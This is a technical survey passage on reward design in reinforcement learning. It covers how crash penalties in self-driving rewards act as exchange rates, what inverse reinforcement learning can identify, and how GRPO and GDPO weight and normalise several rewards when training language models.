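Researchers can also check a reward without running a robot, by reading its weights as exchange rates. Knox, Allievi and colleagues did this in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) for self-driving cars trained by *reinforcement learning*, in which software learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. They reviewed 19 publications and examined ten from 2017 to 2020 in detail, so their results describe research from that period, not the cars now on the road.

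Isele and colleagues published one of the ten rewards in 2018, for crossing junctions. It gave 1 point for reaching the other side and took away 10 points for a collision and 0.01 points for every 0.2 seconds that passed. Each second of delay therefore took away 0.05 points, so a collision was as bad as 200 seconds of waiting.

Knox and colleagues compared the scores that rewards give to two trips. In the first, the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. In the second, it stays parked. Almost anyone would prefer to stay parked, but seven of the nine rewards for which they could do the calculation scored the crash higher. One of the seven was for a racing video game, where real-world safety doesn't apply.

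For the other two, they worked out how much risk of a crash would make driving exactly as good as staying parked. If G is the total reward of a trip and *p* the probability of arriving safely, the car is indifferent when

G(parked) = *p* × G(arrives) + (1 − *p*) × G(crashes)

In the illustration, these totals are −5, 10 and −10, which gives *p* = 0.25. A car that crashed on three trips out of four would then be acceptable under this reward. If each trip is 1 km long and crashes happen halfway, that is one collision every 0.83 km.

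The result depends on the environment even when the weights stay the same. In the junction task, a car that never moved lost 1 point when the time limit was 20 seconds and 3 points when it was 60 seconds, the limit used when something blocked the view. If we ignore the time taken to cross, a car needs at least 4.5 safe crossings per crash to do as well as one that never moves in the first case, but only 1.75 in the second. On the exchange-rate reading, this is consistent, because refusing to cross wastes more time in the second case. Anyone who wanted the same standard of safety at every junction would say that the weights had failed. On either view, 200 seconds of delay is absurdly little to equate with a collision.

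The researchers roughly estimated the collision rate of drunk 16- and 17-year-old American drivers. All nine rewards allowed the car to crash more often than that, and even the strictest allowed a rate about 2,000 times as high.

Designers have a practical reason to set low crash penalties. A car that is still learning crashes often, and a realistic penalty may teach it only to stay still. Knox and colleagues reply that designers can start with a small penalty and raise it to its true value as the driving improves. The low weight then temporarily helps the car learn and doesn't express what the designer wants.

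Trial and error probably contributed too. All eight research teams that described how they chose their rewards had adjusted a weighted sum until the software learned to drive acceptably. Weights chosen this way may suit the simulator, learning algorithm and training length used in the tests, but have unknown effects elsewhere.

As one remedy, Knox and colleagues propose expressing everything in money. In 2020, the US Department of Transportation valued small reductions in the risk of death at the equivalent of $11.6 million per life saved. People can debate such prices openly and reuse them in another environment, which is harder to do with a penalty of 10 points.

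Measuring reward in money doesn't solve every problem, because some preferences aren't linear in the features. Suppose the reward is proportional to the share of the journey completed. A taxi that always stops halfway then scores the same on average as one that completes half of its trips and cancels the rest before setting off. Knox and colleagues would much rather use the second, but no weight on the share completed can express that preference.

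### What behaviour can reveal about a reward

Designers can avoid writing weights by showing the robot what to do and letting it infer the reward. This is called *inverse reinforcement learning*, and it is closely related to the methods that infer drivers' weights from their routes. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) studies what a robot can learn from a person who performs several tasks with the same underlying preferences.

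Behaviour in a single task always fits infinitely many rewards. Rewards that differ only by a constant added to every state lead to the same best behaviour in every task. Any other difference changes the best behaviour in at least one task, so a robot that saw enough different tasks could in principle learn everything it needed.

The speed of learning depends on who chooses the tasks. For the park robot, a park with 10 metres of grass and a 55-metre way round would split the remaining range of 3 to 8 in half. Amin and colleagues' algorithm halves the range for every state at once. It gives the person a choice between staying in a state and moving to a reference state worth zero, and adds a known bonus or penalty for staying. If the person stays, the state's value plus the bonus or penalty must be at least zero. Ten such demonstrations narrow a range from −1 to 1 down to about 0.002.

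Real robots usually have to take tasks as they come. For each task, the robot proposes a behaviour, and the person demonstrates a better one only if the robot has made a mistake, meaning that its proposal falls short by more than some tolerance ε. With *d* features, Amin and colleagues' method makes at most on the order of *d*² log(*d*/ε) mistakes for any sequence of tasks. No method can guarantee fewer than about *d* log(1/ε). Even so, the robot may never learn the true weights. If it crosses the same park every day, for example, it makes no more mistakes but also learns nothing more about grass.

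Some weights can't be inferred from demonstrations in a single environment. If a combination of features has the same total whatever the robot does, its weight can't affect the robot's behaviour. The simplest example is the weight on lava when the map has no lava.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out what different kinds of data leave undetermined about a reward function, even when the data are unlimited. Besides demonstrations, they considered comparisons, in which a person says which of two stretches of behaviour is better. A person who makes mistakes can reveal more than one who doesn't, because perfect answers show only the order of the options. If people make more mistakes when the options are closer in value, the frequency of their mistakes also shows how far apart the options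 are. This requires people to make mistakes in exactly the way the model assumes.

The remaining ambiguity is usually harmless if a robot stays in the environment where it learned, because the rewards that fit the data mostly lead to the same best behaviour there. In a new environment, they may lead to different behaviour. Suppose an action leads to outcome A or outcome B with equal probability, and both have a true value of 0. A reward of +100 for A and −100 for B has the same average, so it fits the demonstrations equally well. If A is nine times as likely as B in the new environment, the true average is still 0, but the learned average is +80.

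Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this. Wherever the probabilities of the outcomes change, you can pick any average value and find a reward that gives it while fitting the original data perfectly. The proof covers demonstrations and any other data that depend on the reward only through such averages. It assumes that the reward can depend on the outcome of an action. If the reward depends only on the current state and the action, this particular freedom to vary it disappears. Restricting the reward to a weighted sum of a few known features also leaves much less freedom, although the park robot shows that a single unknown weight can still send a robot the wrong way. Skalse and colleagues suggest combining data from several environments, since a reward that fits one by accident is less likely to fit them all.

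## Training language models on a weighted sum of rewards

A developer who trains a language model by reinforcement learning has much the same task as the designer of the park robot. The model writes several answers to a prompt, software scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. The score often combines several rewards, such as those for getting a correct result, staying under a length limit and following a required format. Developers usually combine them in a weighted sum with fixed weights.

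Each prompt is a separate problem instance. The model can answer an easy prompt both briefly and correctly, but a brief answer to a hard one may be wrong. The attainable trade-offs also change during training, because learning a shorter solution gives the model a new option.

### Scoring answers against each other

Many developers use *group-relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024. It compares each answer with the other answers to the same prompt:

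advantage = (total reward − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

A positive advantage makes an answer more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. The size determines how strongly.

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two answers. If their total rewards are 0 and 1, the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.71, so the advantages are −0.71 and 0.71. If the totals are 0 and 2, the mean is 1 and the standard deviation is 1.41, so the advantages are the same. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that with two answers, the advantages depend only on the sign of the difference between the total rewards.

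A reward that is the same for every answer to a prompt cancels out of the advantages. If both answers in the first pair earn another 5 points for format, the totals become 5 and 6, but the advantages don't change, so the weight on format has no effect on that prompt.

Suppose a developer gives a correct answer 3 points and a short answer 1 point.

| Two answers to one prompt | Totals | Advantages | Effective weights on correctness and brevity |
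|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and short; correct and long | 4, 3 | 0.71, −0.71 | 0, 1 |
| Correct and short; wrong and short | 4, 1 | 0.71, −0.71 | 1, 0 |
| Correct and long; wrong and short | 3, 1 | 0.71, −0.71 | 1.5, 0.5 |

The last column uses a formula from Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*. If each reward is first put on a scale where its own standard deviation is 1, its effective weight is

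stated weight × standard deviation of the reward / standard deviation of the total

Training pushes the model towards brevity on the first prompt as strongly as towards correctness on the second, although correctness has three times the weight. The two rewards conflict only on the third prompt, where any correctness weight above 1 gives the same advantages. On these prompts, weights of 3 and 1 would therefore train the model exactly as weights of 1.1 and 1 would.

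In larger groups, the sizes of the differences matter. GRPO divides all the reward differences on a prompt by the same number, so the stated exchange rate between rewards holds within each prompt, but a point of reward counts for more on some prompts than on others. This matters because the same network answers every prompt, so a habit of brevity learned on easy problems can carry over to hard ones. If the model learned each prompt separately, the scaling would hardly matter, because it doesn't change which answer to a prompt is best.

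The effective weights also change as the model improves. *SAW* (2026) describes a model learning to use software tools, with equal weights on the rewards for correctness and format. The correctness reward levelled off early while the format reward kept changing. Once all the answers to a prompt earn the same score on one of the rewards, the weight on that reward no longer has any effect for that prompt.

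Another drawback of dividing by the standard deviation is that it magnifies small differences between scores, even meaningless ones. Two answers that score 0.50 and 0.51 also get advantages of −0.71 and 0.71. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that prompts whose answers get nearly the same score produce disproportionately noisy updates. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) defends the division, interpreting it as a way to adapt the size of each training step to the prompt.

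### Normalising each reward separately

Liu and colleagues' method, GDPO, normalises each reward within the group before weighting and adding them. It then rescales the results across the whole batch of prompts. Before this rescaling, the three prompts in the table would get advantages of ±0.71, ±2.12 and ±1.41. Correctness counts three times as much as brevity across the first two prompts, as the developer intended. According to Girgis and colleagues, Ichihara and colleagues had already recommended in 2025 that rewards be normalised before they are added, to stop those with a large spread from dominating.

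Liu and colleagues first compared the methods on tool use, with Qwen2.5 models of 1.5 and 3 billion parameters and equal weights on correctness and format. Over five runs, GDPO raised the smaller model's average accuracy from 30.2 to 32.8 per cent and its average share of correctly formatted answers from 76.3 to 80.7 per cent. The larger model gained 1.7 percentage points in accuracy and 0.6 in correct formatting.

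They also tried a variant of GRPO, used by some developers, that omits the division. Without the division, totals of 0 and 2 count twice as much as totals of 0 and 1. The smaller model's accuracy with this variant was 29.3 per cent, but none of its answers had the right format. The correctness reward ran from −3 to 3 and the format reward only from 0 to 1, so format may have had too little influence, and a larger weight on it might have helped.

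Other work finds problems with adding rewards on different scales. *Decomposer* (2026) warns that a reward with a large spread can dominate the total even when the others have substantial weights. In *Two is better than one* (2026), adding two rewards before normalising gave one about ten times as much influence on training as the other, and accuracy fell. These are good reasons to put rewards on comparable scales, but a fixed conversion could do that without changing the scale from prompt to prompt.

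Normalising each reward separately changes how the rewards trade off within a prompt. Suppose the model writes 16 answers to a prompt. Eight are correct, and all are short except one of the correct ones. The standard deviations are 0.50 for correctness and 0.24 for brevity. With weights of 2 for correctness and 1 for brevity, the long correct answer gets 2 points and a short wrong one gets 1. After separate normalisation, they get about −1.87 and −1.74, so training discourages the long correct answer more than the wrong ones. GRPO would slightly encourage the long correct answer, because its total of 2 is just above the average of 1.94.

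Rownak, Bhatti and Ahmed (2026) prove a general version of this in *Preference-Conditioned Group-Relative Policy Optimization for Terminally Constrained Multi-Objective Control*. As with ranges, normalising each reward first has the same effect as dividing its weight by the reward's standard deviation. If the standard deviations all differ, only a preference with all its weight on one objective stays the same. They trained a controller for a hybrid lorry using six costs, such as fuel use and battery ageing, each already divided by a fixed reference value. When they normalised each cost first, the results varied little with the stated preference, though they retrained only once to test this.

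Girgis and colleagues recommend the opposite, normalising each reward separately before adding them. They trained a driving model and automatically raised the weight on a rule when the model broke it too often. When they added the rewards before normalising, the weight on staying within the drivable area rose almost to its maximum, yet the model still fell short of the target. With separate normalisation, the model improved within about 1,000 training steps.

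The two groups want to preserve different things, and Rownak and colleagues write that "each placement preserves one object and distorts the other." Adding the rewards before normalising them preserves the exchange rate between raw rewards on each prompt, while normalising first preserves each reward's influence relative to how much it varies among the answers, which is closer to the position reading.

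Liu and colleagues also object that adding rewards before normalising them gives the same advantage to different combinations of rewards. *BalCapRL* (2026) proves that this happens whenever the combinations have the same weighted total, and that separate normalisation generally tells them apart. If the weights are read as exchange rates, equal totals should count equally, so the objection is stronger when different totals, such as 1 and 2, get the same advantage. Separate normalisation doesn't always break ties either. In an example from Liu and colleagues, three answers earn 1, 1 and 0 on one reward and 0, 0 and 1 on the other. The normalised rewards are exact opposites and cancel under equal weights, although Liu and colleagues expect GDPO to keep a signal.

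### When a lower weight makes no difference

For competition mathematics, Liu and colleagues used one reward for correct answers and another for answers of at most 4,000 tokens (the pieces of words that models read and write). With equal weights, DeepSeek-R1-7B scored 53.1 per cent on the AIME competition after training with GDPO and 50.2 per cent after training with GRPO. It exceeded the length limit 0.2 per cent of the time with GDPO and 2.1 per cent with GRPO. Before this training, the model scored 55.4 per cent and exceeded the limit 85.6 per cent of the time.

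They then held the weight on correctness at 1 and lowered the weight on length. In a second version, only correct answers could earn the length reward.

| Weight on length | Over-long answers, GRPO | Over-long answers, GDPO | GRPO, length reward for correct answers only | GDPO, length reward for correct answers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 2.1% | 0.2% | 29.2% | 12.3% |
| 0.75 | 2.5% | 1.5% | 38.3% | 31.9% |
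| 0.50 | 2.3% | 0.8% | 43.8% | 32.1% |
| 0.25 | 4.9% | 3.9% | 51.2% | 32.8% |

In the first version, halving the weight made almost no difference with either method. Liu and colleagues attribute this to a difference in difficulty, since the model learns to be brief long before it learns to be correct. They find that weights predict behaviour better in the second version. The GRPO results support this, but with GDPO nearly all the change came between weights of 1.00 and 0.75.

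Another possible explanation is that the weights worked as written, but even the lowest one gave brevity more value relative to correctness than the developer wanted. With a weight of 1, a short wrong answer earns as much as a long correct one, so the model never gains by exceeding the limit. With a weight of 0.5, it gains only if a longer answer raises its chance of being right by more than 50 percentage points. Suppose a long answer to some problem would be right 50 per cent of the time and a short one 30 per cent. The difference is only 20 points, so the short answer scores better on average at all four weights in the table.

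In the second version, a short answer to this problem earns an average of 0.3 × (1 + weight) and a long one 0.5. The long answer is better at weights of 0.25 and 0.50, and the short one at 0.75 and 1.00. Restricting the length reward to correct answers changes the preference itself, because a short wrong answer now earns nothing. This calculation uses raw totals, so it applies more directly to GRPO than to GDPO.

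### Changing the weights during training

Some developers adjust the weights as the model learns. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons for doing this. Rewards level off at different times, and fixed weights can't reach hollows in the Pareto front. The second reason may not apply to language models. Rownak and colleagues cite a 2023 result that weighted sums can reach every Pareto-optimal outcome if a policy can choose at random between actions. Such a policy can mix two extremes, as the workshop did by using a different setting for each of two jobs.

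Lu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems with rewards for accuracy, conciseness and clarity. The clarity reward checked for signs of explicit steps, such as the words "first" and "second". Their main method starts with equal weights and updates them at every step:

new weight ∝ old weight × exp(*c* × influence)

Here *c* sets the speed of change. A reward has high influence if improving it changes the model in a direction that also improves the other rewards, or if the model still has a lot to learn about it. The method doesn't take a human preference as input.

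The table compares this method with three sets of fixed weights. Its figures are averages over the Pareto-optimal versions of the model saved during training. RLOO is an alternative to GRPO that compares each answer with the average of the others.

| Weights on accuracy, conciseness and clarity | GRPO: accuracy, tokens, clarity | RLOO: accuracy, tokens, clarity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50, 0.25, 0.25 | 83.6%, 831, 0.948 | 81.5%, 1,100, 0.905 |
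| Equal | 83.0%, 861, 0.960 | 82.0%, 847, 0.937 |
| 0.25, 0.375, 0.375 | 83.5%, 842, 0.950 | 83.0%, 824, 0.940 |
| Adjusted during training | 83.6%, 650, 0.980 | 82.0%, 701, 0.980 |

The fixed weights predicted the trade-off poorly. Under GRPO, doubling the weight on accuracy from 0.25 to 0.50 raised accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points, and the answers became slightly shorter. Under RLOO, the highest weight on accuracy gave the lowest accuracy.

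The adjusted weights were no easier to interpret. The weight on conciseness soon fell from a third to about 0.2, yet this method produced the shortest answers. This may be partly because the conciseness reward compares each answer with the average length of earlier ones, so the standard becomes stricter as the model's answers get shorter.

Their other method keeps the developer's weights but multiplies the whole reward by a factor between 0.5 and 2. The factor is higher when the latest version of the model extends the Pareto front. Under standard GRPO this should make almost no difference, because scaling every total equally leaves the advantages unchanged. But in the setting that favoured accuracy, GRPO reached 85.0 per cent with 619 tokens when the factor was used, and 83.2 per cent with 701 tokens when it wasn't. If the researchers used the standard division, gaps of this size can probably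 arise by chance.

*PersonalPlan* (2026) uses a simpler rule in a system that plans programming lessons. Three weights each start at one third, stay there for the first 50 steps and then change every 100 steps, depending on how the average rewards compare with a target. A separate penalty for invalid plans keeps its full size even if every plan in a group is invalid. But GRPO then normalises the total, so a penalty that is equal for the whole group drops out.

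### Whether adaptive weights beat fixed ones

Researchers had a similar debate about *multi-task learning*, in which one network learns several tasks and training minimises the sum of their errors. Many had proposed special methods for balancing the tasks. *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (Kurin, De Palma and colleagues, 2022) found that a plain sum did as well as these methods or better, in both supervised and reinforcement learning, when combined with standard techniques for regularising and stabilising training. The paper suggests that many of the special methods work partly as regularisation. *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?* (Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2022) found in large experiments on language and vision tasks that the special methods brought no improvement over training on a weighted average. The researchers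 also warned that common training mistakes can make results look worse than they need to be.

Lu and colleagues' results are open to the same doubt. They tested the same three fixed weightings in both of their main experiments, but the experiments used different learning-rate schedules and limits on update size. Under GRPO, the weights that favoured conciseness and clarity gave answers of 842 tokens in one experiment and 650 in the other. This difference is far larger than any between the fixed weightings within either experiment. The run with 650 tokens had an accuracy of 83.7 per cent and a clarity of 0.970, almost identical to the best adaptive result. The adaptive method also took 24 hours to train on eight processors, compared with 14 hours for the method with the multiplying factor. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that their methods helped little on two other models, for which shorter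 answers meant lower accuracy.

A newer comparison is more favourable to adaptive weights. Girgis and colleagues set target rates for correctness, format and whole-number answers, and raised the weight on any target the model missed. The remaining objective was to keep answers short. They compared this method with GDPO on school mathematics problems, using Qwen2.5 models of three sizes.

| Model size (billion parameters) | GDPO: correct, tokens | Adaptive weights: correct, tokens |
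|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 62.9%, 297 | 71.2%, 293 |
| 3 | 77.0%, 330 | 80.2%, 350 |
| 7 | 76.8%, 127 | 88.7%, 257 |

For the smallest model, adaptive weights gave much higher accuracy at the same answer length. For the largest, they gave higher accuracy but answers twice as long, so neither method was better on both measures. GDPO with a higher weight on correctness might have come closer to the adaptive result. The adaptive method has a practical advantage for a developer who knows the accuracy they need but not the weights that would produce it.

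### Inferring priorities from weights and behaviour

Readers can learn little from published weights without the rest of the training recipe. In Liu and colleagues' tool-use experiment, the weights were equal, but going from the worst to the best correctness score earned six times as many points as getting the format right. To work out the exchange rate between rewards, a reader also needs to know whether the developer normalised them before or after adding them, and whether some rewards depended on others. Even then, the exchange rate reflects what the developer wrote, which may differ from what they wanted. As in inverse reward design, the weights are better evidence of the developer's intentions if we know which prompts the developer tested them on.

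The trained model's average behaviour is also weak evidence of the weights used to train it. In the GRPO runs on AIME, a model that exceeded the length limit about 2 per cent of the time could have been trained with a length weight of 0.50, 0.75 or 1.00. A model may also be brief because it was already brief before this training, or because of a setting such as the learning rate.

A researcher can learn more from individual problems, especially if longer answers would improve accuracy by a known amount. Suppose the rewards are for correctness and length, as in the first version of Liu and colleagues' experiment. Suppose also that the model gives short answers to problems on which longer ones would raise its accuracy from 30 to 50 per cent. If it has learned to maximise its reward on those problems, the weight on length must be at least 0.2 of the weight on correctness. Problems with larger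 and smaller gains would narrow the range of possible weights. But this assumes that the model can recognise which problems need a longer answer, so the researcher would have to check that first.
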